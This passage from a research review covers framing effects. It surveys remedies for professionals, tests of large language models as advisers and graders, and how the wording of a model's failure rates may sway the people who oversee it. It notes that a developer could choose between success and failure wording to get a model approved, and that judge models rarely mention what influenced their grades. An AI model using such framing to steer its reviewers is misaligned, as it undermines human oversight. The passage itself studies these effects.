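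Garcia-Retamero and Dhami think the pictures encouraged the officers to process the quantities more precisely. In their analysis, officers who judged the technique equally accurate in both frames also tended to make the same recommendation in both, and this accounted for the benefit of the pictures. Their explanation is plausible, but the officers gave both answers at the same sitting, so the analysis can't establish that the accuracy judgment came first. Fuzzy-trace theory could also explain the result, because someone who sees a large block of one colour and a small block of the other may take away the same gist ("mostly works, sometimes fails") whatever the wording of the legend.

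The icon array made the officers consistent and more confident, but it left out evidence they needed, namely how often the technique flagged people who were no danger. The figures covered only suspects who went on to attack, so a technique that labelled every suspect dangerous would have identified 100 in 100. An officer who recommended the tested technique in both frames satisfied description invariance but may still have made a bad recommendation.

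There is little evidence on whether the benefit of icon arrays lasts. *The influence of skills, message frame, and visual aids* (Garcia-Retamero and Cokely, 2014) found that framed messages with icon arrays increased young adults' reported condom use over three weeks by changing their attitudes and intentions. That result concerns how long a persuasive message works, not whether seeing an icon array helps people resist framing in a later message without one. But the benefit may not need to last if an organisation puts an array in every report, because its staff will then have one each time.

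The format is harder to use for rare events. A rate of 91 in 100 fits easily on a page, but a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would need 10,000 symbols, and the reader could miss the single odd one. The police experiment tested attribute framing of one technique's success rate, so it doesn't show that a picture would change how people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble.

### When accountability should help

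Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to others. Process accountability means defending how one reached the decision, and outcome accountability means answering for its result. Philip Tetlock's experiments in the 1980s found that people who expected to justify their views were less prone to overweight the first evidence they read, and judged more realistically how likely they were to be right. Neither error is a framing effect, though, and accountability doesn't improve every kind of judgment. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports that having to defend how they reached their estimates changed neither people's accuracy nor the strategies they used.

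In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on accountability and concluded that only some kinds make people think more self-critically. People are most likely to do so when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also want accuracy, care more about the process than the outcome, be reasonably well informed and have a legitimate reason to ask about their judgments. People who know what the audience thinks can just agree with it, and those who learn of the audience only after choosing tend to defend their choice.

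Lerner and Tetlock expected accountability, even to the right audience, to reduce biases that come from inattention and to have no effect on those that people can overcome only with special training. It could strengthen a bias when the biased option is also the easiest to justify.

Framing could belong in any of these categories. Noticing that 400 deaths leave 200 survivors takes attention rather than training. But a reader who notices this must still choose between two programmes with the same expected value and justify her choice to an audience. Each frame makes the option it favours easy to defend. "I made sure that some people were saved" sounds sensible in the gain frame, as does "I couldn't accept 400 certain deaths" in the loss frame.

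### Direct tests on framing

In most direct tests, experimenters asked people to write down a reason for their choice, assuming this would make them think harder, but did not include a real audience. LeBoeuf and Shafir review the earlier experiments, whose results conflict.

| Experiment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fagley and Miller (1987); Levin and Chapman (1990) | Everyone gave reasons | Framing effects remained, but there was no comparison group |
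| Miller and Fagley (1991) | Half gave reasons | Effects in two problems without reasons, and in a different problem with them |
| Takemura (1993) | Gave reasons | 54% gambled in the gain frame and 81% in the loss frame |
| Takemura (1994) | Gave reasons | No framing effect |
| Sieck and Yates (1997) | Considered the problem for 50 minutes and gave reasons | Smaller effect, with an 18-point gap left in the disease problem |

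Takemura did not count the 1993 result as a framing effect, because most people gambled in both frames. LeBoeuf and Shafir rightly disagree, because the wording still changed people's choices. The gap between the frames was 27 percentage points, a Cohen's h of about 0.59, which is almost exactly what the 49-country survey found in people who had not given reasons.

The evidence for the other apparent successes is also weak. Several of Miller and Fagley's problems showed no framing effect whether or not participants gave reasons, so it is hard to credit giving reasons when an effect was absent. In Sieck and Yates's experiment, the 50-minute wait might have weakened the effect because people forgot the exact wording. A busy manager is also unlikely to spend 50 minutes on one page.

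LeBoeuf and Shafir then ran a larger experiment with 365 Princeton undergraduates and seven problems. They acknowledge that some of the problems changed more than the description, but the set included the disease problem and the choice between surgery and radiation. Each student saw one frame of a problem, and about half had to give a brief reason for every choice.

All seven problems produced framing effects, and giving reasons did not significantly reduce any of them. In the disease problem, 28% of the students gambled in the gain frame and 68% in the loss frame. In the cancer problem, the effect was clear among students who gave reasons but not significant among those who did not. One speculative explanation is that students who had to defend a choice needed a number to cite, and got one by wrongly adding up the misleading cumulative death figures that Macchi and Zulato identified. With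 many comparisons in the experiment, this one significant result could also be due to chance.

A single problem in this experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit from giving reasons. About 58 students answered each version of the disease problem, so the estimate of how much giving reasons changed the framing gap has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. The lack of a consistent benefit across seven problems is more convincing evidence that giving reasons didn't help. Students with a high need for cognition were no less affected by the frames, and the correlation between need-for-cognition scores and the tendency to follow the frames was 0.02.

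Query theory may explain why listing the merits of each option seems to help when giving a reason does not. Students who list merits have to look for arguments for both options before choosing, while those who give a reason only have to explain the option they prefer, and the frame has already brought the arguments for that option to mind.

Thinking harder can even enlarge the framing effect. Igou and Bless (2007), in *On undesirable consequences of thinking*, manipulated accountability in one experiment and decision time in another, and found the strongest effects when people had the motivation and the opportunity to think hard. They argue that a short, ambiguous problem leaves gaps, and that people who think about it more use the frame to fill more of them. Consistent with this, extra effort did not increase the effect when the context left less to fill in. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami mention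 a similar finding from 1996, in which the effect disappeared once a causal explanation showed how the two descriptions were connected. Asking people to try harder may therefore be less effective than giving them a fuller account of the case.

Professionals often justify their views to colleagues before a decision, and a group might notice an equivalent description that one person missed. Milch (2008) compared the choices of individuals with those of groups that already existed outside the laboratory. In the risky-choice problem, the groups showed a framing effect similar to that of individuals. If everyone at a meeting has read the same description, discussion may give them more reasons for the choice its wording favors.

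### An audience that approves of the framing effect

Accountability could also fail because the audience may prefer decision makers who show the bias. Mayiwar cites research by Dorison and Heller (2022), who found that people trust decision makers more, and see them as more effective leaders, when their choices are sensitive to frames. A leader who takes the same risk however the outcomes are worded is following the standard theory of rational choice, but observers may think she is indifferent to losses.

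Such an audience can even produce a framing effect in someone who has none. Suppose that a hospital director slightly prefers a sure plan for layoffs, and that the preference is worth 1 unit to her whatever the wording. Her board's approval is worth 2 units, and the board favours the sure plan when it reads about jobs saved and the gamble when it reads about jobs lost. (The numbers are invented.)

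| What the board reads | Sure plan | Gamble | Director's choice when accountable | Director's choice in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs saved | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 | Sure plan | Sure plan |
| Jobs lost | 1 | 2 | Gamble | Sure plan |

When the director decides in private, her choice satisfies description invariance, meaning that it doesn't depend on how the plans are worded. When she has to answer to the board, her choice changes with the wording, even though she understands that the plans are the same. Training her in statistics wouldn't help, because she switches after correctly predicting what her board will reward, not because she has made a statistical error.

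This is the situation Lerner and Tetlock warn about, in which people know the audience's views and the biased choice is the easiest to defend. A board could avoid it by keeping its preference private and asking the director how she would have decided if the report had described the jobs the other way. She would then have to defend any switch, which a single sympathetic choice would have hidden. It isn't clear how often professionals adjust to an audience like this. Dorison and Heller's finding concerns what observers think of decision makers, and an experiment would still have to show that decision makers anticipate these opinions and change their choices.

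### Which remedies have the best evidence for professionals

Evidence from professionals should count most, but a controlled experiment on students can be more informative than an uncontrolled one on doctors. The earlier comparisons found similar framing effects in experts and novices, so a remedy that works on students has a reasonable chance of working on professionals. The table ranks the remedies on that basis.

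| Rank and remedy | Tested on professionals? | Best evidence of a benefit | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Icon arrays | Yes, 60 senior police officers | Gap of at most 10 points, compared with about 40 for numbers | Held a week later, with the array shown again |
| 2. Reversing the order of reasons | No separate result | Effect fell from d = 0.92 to 0.39 | Not established |
| 3. Listing the merits of each option | No, undergraduates | No significant effect in two cases that otherwise showed one | Not established |
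| 4. Showing both frames | Yes, but without a clear benefit | Second answers agree more with first ones | Not established |
| 5. Statistics courses | Yes, 93 residents | Gap fell from 17 to 11 points, with no control group | Not established |
| 6. Giving reasons or expecting to be accountable | No direct comparison | Conflicting, with some effects growing | Not established |

The top ranking is provisional because it depends on one experiment with 30 officers in each group and a single invented technique. The second remedy has been tested on far more participants and would rank first if the police study failed to replicate. The two could also be combined in a report that includes an icon array and an instruction to begin with the case against the option the report seems to favour.

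Accountability is last because the evidence on it conflicts, not because anyone has shown that it fails among professionals. A proper test would randomly assign doctors to one of two frames and tell half of each group beforehand that a well-informed colleague with unknown views would ask how they reached their decision. If the gap between frames is normally 16 points, as in Geneva, the test would need about 1,200 doctors in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that accountability halves it. To detect that accountability eliminates the gap, the test would need about 300 per group, or 1,200 in total, which is fewer than the 1,431 doctors who answered the Geneva survey.

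## Framing effects in AI models that advise or review

Professionals increasingly ask an AI model to read the evidence for them, then act on its advice or summary. If the model gave the same advice however the evidence was worded, consulting it might work better than any of the remedies above. But if the wording affects the model, the professional may find the effect harder to correct than in an ordinary report. For example, a physician who reads that 4% of patients died can work out that 96% survived, but if the model only advises against the drug, the physician has no figures to convert and can't tell whether survival rates would have led to different advice.

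Models also review the work of other models. In "LLM-as-a-judge" systems, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, grades generated text in place of or alongside a human reviewer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that an earlier grade can remain in the text the model reads at the next stage, so a distorted first grade could influence later ones.

Experimenters can show a model each frame in a new conversation, so it can't repeat a remembered answer as a person might. They can then directly count how often its answer reverses between frames, as long as they also measure how often its answer changes when the wording stays the same.

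### GPT-4 and the lung cancer problem

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on clinical cases designed to reveal ten cognitive biases. In the lung cancer case, GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of its answers when the case used survival figures and in 12% when it used mortality figures.

The 63-point gap is nearly twice the 34-point gap found in physicians, although the physicians were imagining their own treatment, while GPT-4 was playing a clinician. In *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, Petrova (2025) explains that the researchers told the model to answer as 500 different clinicians, varying in specialty, experience, gender and location. None of these characteristics protected it from the framing effect, so telling a model to act as an experienced doctor doesn't seem to help.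 Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect in the same case.

Warning a model about cognitive biases didn't help much either. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) told an OpenAI model to keep these biases in mind. Its answers became 50% longer and mentioned cognitive biases over 100 times as often, but overall bias across the ten cases fell by only 6.9%.

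Both models in the 2024 study are now several generations old. Later experiments have used newer models and many more problems, but not the lung cancer case.

### Advice about the same probability

The largest strict test of equivalence framing in AI advice is the benchmark in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). It contains 240 invented decisions about healthcare, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each decision appears with four chances of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), and each of these has a gain, a loss and a neutral version, which makes 2,880 prompts. For example, the gain version might give a 60% chance of success and the loss version a 40% chance of not succeeding. Two people checked that the gain and loss versions matched in every other respect.

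Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each proposed action. The answer differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of comparisons, but it switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. Most changes followed one of two patterns:

- In 1,301 of the 6,644 comparisons, "uncertain" in the gain frame became "no" in the loss frame.
- In another 681, "yes" in the gain frame became "uncertain" in the loss frame.

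These two patterns account for 92% of all the changes, and both make the model less favourable to acting when it reads about failure.

The 32.4% counts every change regardless of direction, so it is not a framing gap. The published counts imply that the loss frame lowered the share of "yes" answers by 8 to 11 points and raised the share of "no" answers by 17 to 20. The shift in "no" answers is about as large as the 15 to 18 points in most of the experiments on physicians, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

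The share of answers that changed ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 22.8% and GPT-5 at 33.4%. The models also rated the proposed actions as riskier in the loss frame, by an average of 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20%, but only 0.11 points when it was 80%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested two remedies on three of the models, using 32 of the decisions.

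| Comparison | Share of answers that differed |
|---|---|
| Gain and loss, original wording | 36.8% |
| Gain and loss, conversational wording | 34.2% |
| Gain and loss, with an instruction to identify and use both probabilities | 22.8% |
| Gain and loss, with both probabilities stated in a standard form | 6.7% |
| Same frame repeated, conversational wording | 7.1% |

Stating both probabilities reduced the disagreement to about the ordinary variation between repeated answers. Using a standard form for every description is the first of Tversky and Kahneman's two routes to invariance. The result is useful but not very surprising, since the standard form also makes the two prompts more alike. It does not show that the advice improved. A standard form that always begins with the chance of success could make the answers consistent but too favourable, because the order of the figures may also act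 as a frame.

Information leakage could justify some of the original changes. A user who writes about a 40% chance of failure may be more worried than one who writes about a 60% chance of success, and a good adviser might take that into account. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that advice may reasonably vary when the user's preferences are unclear. But this justification is weaker when the model takes its figures from a database or a form.

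### Choosing between a sure option and a gamble

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested risky-choice framing with four problems, one each about an outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. Each problem offered a choice between a sure option that would keep a third of what was at stake and a gamble that would keep all or none of it. Each had a gain version and a loss version.

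Before choosing, a model could read up to two, three or four of seven cards about the options, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. In another condition it saw no cards. The table gives the framing gap in percentage points, based on 120 answers per frame in nearly every cell.

| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
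| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |

Without cards, five of the six gaps were well above the 20 to 30 points typical of laypeople. Two cards reduced the gap in every model, but GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none, so more information doesn't reliably reduce framing effects.

The reductions may also overstate the benefit of information, because most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble. All six models already chose the sure option at least 83% of the time in the gain frame, so a general push towards that option would mainly change their answers in the loss frame. This would shrink the gap even if the models remained just as sensitive to wording. Cards with equally good arguments for both options would separate the two explanations.

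Chandramouli and Gernand did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared reasoning and conversational models in a study of 20 models and 360 people. The reasoning models were insensitive to gain and loss framing, while the conversational models were highly sensitive to it, more so than the people. Comparisons of related models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused this difference.

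However, this test may not have used equivalent descriptions. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it chooses an option in the gain version as often as it rejects that option in the loss version. This scoring makes sense if the loss version replaces a chance of winning $100 with a chance of losing $100, making the better option the worse one. But winning and losing $100 are different outcomes, so a model can pass by calculating which option pays more on average.

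The questions in the advice benchmark can't be settled by such a calculation, and framing still affected reasoning models there. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study, changed its answer between frames in 32.6% of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. The accountants and students in the earlier experiments also seemed to rely less on wording when the numbers favoured one option. Reasoning may protect models from framing effects mainly when arithmetic can settle the question.

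### When the choice stays fixed but the probabilities move

Some AI systems return a choice and a set of probabilities for other software to use, instead of written advice. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, Jev. It chose the right answer every time on nine puzzles of the kind used in the cognitive reflection test, including the bat-and-ball problem.

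Jev's choices also looked almost perfectly consistent on a standard framing problem. It chose the sure option in all 500 gain-frame answers and 97% of the loss-frame answers. But the loss frame raised the average probability it assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points.

Jev returns whichever option has the higher probability, so a large shift in probability can leave the choice unchanged. With two options, its confidence score is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the chosen option. Confidence averaged about 90% in the gain frame, so the sure option had a probability of about 95% and the gamble about 5%. Adding 34 percentage points to the gamble's probability raises it to 39% and lowers the sure option's to 61%. Jev still returns the sure option, but its confidence falls to about 22%.

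That fall in confidence could change whether a person decides the case. If a company's software acts on Jev's choice when confidence is above 50% and otherwise asks a person to decide, it would act automatically in the gain frame but ask a person about the same case in the loss frame.

In a rewritten version of the problem, Jev chose the sure option in all 1,000 answers, but the loss frame lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 points instead of raising it. A developer therefore couldn't remove the effect by subtracting a fixed amount from every loss-frame estimate.

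### Same facts, different emphasis

Other studies use "framing" to mean changes in emphasis, so their results don't show how models respond to equivalent descriptions. In the largest of these studies, *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 24,070 moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas. They rewrote each dilemma to bring out certain values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or make one option more vivid. On average, models changed their decision in 28.6% of cases.

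Hwang and colleagues tried to preserve the facts, but in one of their examples a post with "harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader couldn't infer either description from the other. They also deliberately worded the rewrites to favour the option that the model had originally rejected.

Ordinary paraphrases provide a baseline for judging the framing effect. The table averages the published results for the three small open models in the main experiment.

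| Type of rewriting | Decisions changed | Decisions changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on values | 41% | 20% |
| Short-term or long-term emphasis | 30% | 20% |
| Vividness | 13% | 15% |

Emphasising values had a clear effect, but vivid wording changed no more decisions than a paraphrase did. Much of the 28.6% therefore seems to reflect general instability rather than the intended frames.

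Hwang and colleagues found that existing remedies, including instructions in the prompt, did not substantially reduce the problem. Their method, VALIGN, gives the model a stable set of values, adjusts its internal activity towards decisions that fit those values, and removes patterns linked to time and vividness. It consistently reduced the number of changed decisions. But a hospital or court that uses a commercial model usually can't alter the model's internal activity. Consistency with fixed values also isn't always desirable, because a description that emphasises another value may raise a relevant consideration.

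Technical language doesn't seem to make models less susceptible to leading questions. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) tested how the framing of patients' questions affects agreement between models' medical answers. Framing reduced agreement from 76.1% to 71.5% when the questions used technical terms, and from 75.5% to 71.9% when they used plain language. The difference between the two reductions was not significant.

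Much of the evidence on models that grade other models concerns labels and earlier scores. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that graders preferred answers labelled as recent, and that labels naming an expert or human source also affected their verdicts. The graders' written reasons almost never mentioned either kind of label. A label adds information, so this isn't equivalence framing, but the finding suggests that a grader's explanation is a poor guide to what influenced the grade.

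Framing can also distort auditors' tests of models. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) found in *DeFrame* that measured social bias varied significantly between positive and negative wordings of the test questions. The difference was generally smaller in larger models, though not in every setting. An auditor who uses only one wording could therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's bias.

### Mathematical form as a check

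Removing the story from a problem might show whether its wording causes a framing effect. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) asked five models to choose between options with equal expected values in business, career, sporting and military stories. In some stories, the models' choices differed greatly between the gain and loss versions, but these differences vanished when Payne presented the problems in purely mathematical form.

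However, the gain and loss stories described different situations. In the gain version of the sports problem, a team is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version it is 15 points behind. The models chose the most aggressive strategy in less than 1% of answers when the team was tied and in 86% when it was behind. A coach who is losing badly has a good reason to take risks, so the mathematical version removed relevant facts as well as the frame.

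Payne also tested the mathematical version on only two models, GPT-4o and o3. In the story versions, models that calculated expected values did not show consistently smaller framing effects, so asking a model to include the calculation in its answer is not a substitute for removing the story.

A purely mathematical version would be hard to use as a routine check. Someone has to decide what the numbers represent, and that decision can preserve the frame. For example, the sure programme in the disease problem could be written as either +200 or −400. A medical case also contains facts that should affect the decision but have no obvious numerical value.

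A more practical check would change only how the probabilities in a case are stated. A hospital could submit one version with survival rates and another with mortality rates, in separate conversations, and ask a doctor to review any case in which the advice differs. Jev's results suggest comparing the probabilities as well as the choices. This check would catch some framing effects, but two matching answers could still both be wrong.

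### Familiar problems and repeated answers

Models' training data may include the classic framing problems and their published results. A model could then show a framing effect because it repeats the usual human answers, or hide one because it has learned the answer that textbooks recommend. Chandramouli and Gernand found that most of the gap that remained after GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o read cards came from the outbreak problem worded in deaths, which closely resembles the original disease problem. They could not tell whether the models had recognised the problem or were reacting to the mention of deaths.

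In another classic problem, Jev had to choose which is more likely, that a person has a certain job or that the person has the job and also belongs to an activist group. The second can't be more likely, because everyone who fits it also fits the first. Jev answered the original version correctly all 500 times and a rewritten version incorrectly all 500 times, with average confidence of about 95% in its wrong answers. Imperatrice and colleagues can't prove that memory of the original version explains the difference, but a company that tested only that version would have wrongly concluded that Jev doesn't make this mistake.

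Sample size remains a limitation even when the problems are unfamiliar. The 500 clinicians in the GPT-4 experiment were 500 sets of instructions to one model, so their answers can't be treated like those of 500 physicians. More answers give a more precise estimate of how that model responds to that case, but they reveal little about other models or cases. Chandramouli and Gernand collected 11,519 choices, but from only six models and four basic problems. Without cards, two rewordings of those problems changed the framing gap by up to 50 points, depending on the model. None of these experiments included the strongest general-purpose models available by autumn 2026, so the size of the effect in those models remains uncertain.

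The lack of independence also matters when organisations use the models. If 100 physicians read the same trial report, some may notice that its results could be described in an equivalent way, and others may disagree about the treatment for unrelated reasons. If all 100 instead ask the same model about the report, they may get effectively the same opinion, and the report's wording could shift all their judgements in the same direction.

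## What the evidence implies for technical experts who oversee AI

An overseer is a person or AI model that reviews an AI system's behaviour and decides whether to approve, restrict or stop it. Human overseers include engineers at the company that built the system, safety researchers and outside auditors. A search of the literature found no experiment in which any of these people judged an AI system from equivalent descriptions of its behaviour, although one may exist. The conclusions about them in this section are therefore inferences from studies of other professions and from experiments in which other people judged AI.

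Software engineering is the closest profession tested so far. Graf-Vlachy (2023), in *The Risk-Taking Software Engineer*, asked professional developers to imagine a project that would miss its deadline by six weeks because some requirements were wrongly implemented. They chose between a cautious response and a risky one, worded either as gains or as losses. *Sometimes You Just Gotta Risk It for the Biscuit* (2024), which studies the subject in students, reports that the loss wording made the developers substantially more willing to take the risk. Familiarity with software evidently didn't prevent the framing effect, though choosing how to rescue a late project is quite different from judging a failure rate.

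Graf-Vlachy also points out that a review of biases in software engineering had found only three studies of framing. These either barely treated the subject or changed the substance of the task, for example by calling a desired feature a "requirement" or an "idea". Research on AI safety also uses the word "framing" loosely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares instructions for attacking a model to expose its weaknesses, but some versions include examples or definitions of harm that others leave out.

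### Accuracy rate or error rate

Two recent experiments described an AI system's performance to people in strictly equivalent ways. In the larger one, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025, *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*) asked 468 people recruited online to choose one of three AI systems for a hospital, an employer, a lender or a court. The most accurate system was also the hardest to understand. Half of the participants read that the systems had accuracy rates of 75%, 85% and 95%, and the other half read that they had error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%.

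Compared with people who read error rates, those who read accuracy rates trusted their chosen system more and thought it more competent, both by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the wording had no significant effect on which system they chose. If half of those reading error rates favoured accuracy over transparency, the estimate implies that about 45% of those reading accuracy rates would do so. The margin of error runs from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise, so a modest effect is possible, but one as large as the 16.5 points among the Geneva doctors is unlikely. The direction of the estimate fits the earlier explanation that a given difference looks larger between small numbers than between large ones.

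Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, measured whether people followed an AI's bad advice. In their first experiment, 175 students played clinicians who classified tissue samples by the share of dark and light cells. An invented AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and got 10 of them wrong, always on samples with the same mix of cells. Before starting, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest received no figure.

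Students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer mistakes on the misleading samples than students who were given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. They did not differ significantly from students who read "80% correct" (p = .997 after correction for multiple comparisons), so the data don't establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. Students later estimated the AI's error rate at 35% on average after "80% correct" and 27% after "20% wrong", the opposite of what that conclusion would suggest. The answers in the "80% correct" group varied widely, so a few students may have entered the share of correct answers by mistake.

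Earlier experiments with similar wording had conflicting results. Vicente and Matute write that Lacson and colleagues (2005) found a difference in how people used a diagnostic aid described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect, while Kim and Song (2020, 2023) found no difference between an 80% accuracy rate and a 20% error rate. Hunsicker and colleagues, however, report that people in Kim and Song's 2020 study accepted more of the AI's suggestions in the positive frame. In both accounts, people accepted the most advice when they had no performance figure. Whether people see a figure may therefore matter more than how it is worded.

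Wording may also matter less when people can watch the system at work. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 30 people, nearly all students, in a driving simulator. Before each trip, participants read about the system's chance of success or its chance of failure, in words such as "relatively high" and "relatively low". The wording had no significant effect on their trust or on how often they followed the system's suggestions. They followed them every time when the system was always right, 76% of the time when it was right 75% of the time, and 52% of the time when it was right half the time. Participants could see the road for themselves, but an auditor reading a summary has no such direct check. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

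*Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) likewise reports that framing an AI tool's recommendations positively or negatively had no significant effect on hiring decisions. The experiment varied the framing of the advice rather than of the tool's error rate, so it is less direct evidence of how overseers judge a system.

### When the formats carry different information

*The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 51 oncologists estimated how long three invented patients with advanced lung cancer would live, then answered again after seeing a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm. The prediction gave a range in months, a comparison with the doctor's other patients ("a poor prognosis"), or both. These formats were not equivalent, because nobody can work out "18 to 24 months" from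 "an intermediate prognosis". The difference resembles the one between absolute and relative risk figures.

| Format of the prediction | Accurate estimates | Change from 54.9% without the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the doctor's other patients | 56.8% | +2.0 points |
| Months | 82.3% | +27.4 points |
| Both | 88.2% | +33.4 points |

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a doctor who copied the algorithm was marked as accurate. An estimate counted as accurate if it fell within a third of a benchmark, and the range in months was centred on that benchmark. Even so, the result shows that experts can't recover a number that a report leaves out.

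The better estimates changed almost none of the doctors' decisions about palliative care or end-of-life planning. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have stuck to the answers they had just given, or that the new estimates did not cross the threshold at which they would act. Guidelines also recommended both for all three patients. An overseer might similarly revise her opinion of a model after reading a new figure without changing her decision about the model.

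He and Buijsman also found that explaining an AI's stated accuracy with familiar analogies was not enough to make participants rely on the AI appropriately in a loan prediction task, possibly because participants overrated their own ability at the task.

### Departures from a Bayesian standard

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (August 2026), Cheng, Chan and colleagues examine whether an AI's wording makes people use its information badly. They define rhetorical misalignment as a shortfall in a real reader's payoff compared with that of an ideal reader, who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. For example, if the ideal reader of a summary would choose correctly in 90% of cases and real readers do so in 86% (both figures are invented), the wording has lowered accuracy by 4 percentage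 points.

This standard differs from description invariance. A reader can violate invariance without measurable loss if the two options are equally good. She can also satisfy it by making the same bad choice under every wording, and still fall short of the ideal reader.

In the human part of the study, 162 people who reported medical training answered questions from the American medical licensing examination, read an AI model's analysis, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the models, 2.81% of answers changed from right to wrong. Cheng and colleagues attribute such changes partly to the language of the analyses, and some participants said a particular phrase had swayed them.

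But the 2.81% is not a framing effect, because no participants read the same facts in two wordings. Participants who began with the right answer abandoned it in 10.3% of cases when the AI's answer was wrong and 5.6% when the AI's answer was right, which suggests that false content caused some of the harm. Ordinary second thoughts could also account for some of it. Even the two statements in the paper's opening example, "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects", aren't equivalent, because a patient who doesn't improve may not suffer adverse effects.

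Cheng and colleagues then held the facts constant and replaced the human readers with an AI model in two roles, one following Bayesian principles and the other imitating human biases. The two roles disagreed about 1% of the time when reading text by GPT-5.1 or Gemini-2.5-Pro, and 15% of the time when reading text by Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. This test compared two simulated readers of one text, not responses to two wordings. It gives some reason to think larger models' wording is less of a problem, but it doesn't show how an engineer would respond to it.

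| Experiment | Who judged | Strictly equivalent wording? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunsicker and colleagues | 468 people online | Yes | Slightly more trust with accuracy rates, no significant change in choice |
| Vicente and Matute, first experiment | 175 students | Yes | No significant difference between the wordings |
| Li and colleagues | 30 people, mostly students | Roughly, in words without numbers | No significant difference in trust or compliance |
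| Parikh and colleagues | 51 oncologists | No | Better estimates from months, decisions almost unchanged |
| Cheng and colleagues, human study | 162 people with medical training | No | More right answers overall, with 2.81% changed from right to wrong |
| Cheng and colleagues, simulation | An AI model in two roles | Same facts, but no comparison of two frames | Small gaps for larger models |

### Two models that rarely break their instructions

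An invented example shows what an overseer might face. A company tests two models and records how often each stays within its instructions.

| Description | Model A | Model B | Comparison it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays within its instructions | 99.8% | 99.5% | Both are nearly perfect, 0.3 points apart |
| Breaks its instructions | 0.2% | 0.5% | B breaks them 2.5 times as often |
| Breaks per 1,000 runs | 2 | 5 | B has 3 more |
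| Breaks per million runs | 2,000 | 5,000 | B has 3,000 more |

The first two rows are equivalent, but the square-root curve used earlier gives a rough idea of how different they feel. The difference between the models is √99.8 − √99.5 ≈ 0.015 in the first row and √0.5 − √0.2 ≈ 0.26 in the second, about 17 times as large. An overseer who reads the first row may treat the models as equally safe and choose the cheaper one. If she reads the second, she may reject B as unsafe.

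Both reactions ignore the cost of a break. Suppose B saves the company $5 more per run than A. B also causes 0.003 more breaks per run, so it is the better choice only if the average break costs less than $5 / 0.003, or about $1,667. B is clearly better if a typical break is a badly formatted email, but A is better if it is a deleted customer database. An overseer who does this calculation will get the same answer from either row.

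The wording could have a different effect when she judges one model alone. Reporting failures ("breaks its instructions in 0.5% of runs") sounds like a warning, so it would probably lower approval of either model compared with reporting successes ("stays within its instructions in 99.5% of runs"), which sounds like praise. When she compares the two models, though, reporting failures makes A look better. A developer who wants A approved might therefore prefer to report successes if A is the only candidate and failures if A is competing with B.

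Both rows also leave out the number of test runs. If the company tested each model 1,000 times, it saw 2 breaks from A and 5 from B. The difference of 0.3 percentage points then has a margin of error of about 0.5 points, so B's higher rate could easily be chance. With 10,000 runs each, the margin falls to about 0.16 points and the difference is clear.

### One frame for a whole panel

A company can cancel out errors that differ from one reviewer to the next by asking three people to review the model and following the majority, but this doesn't remove the effect of a frame that all three have read.

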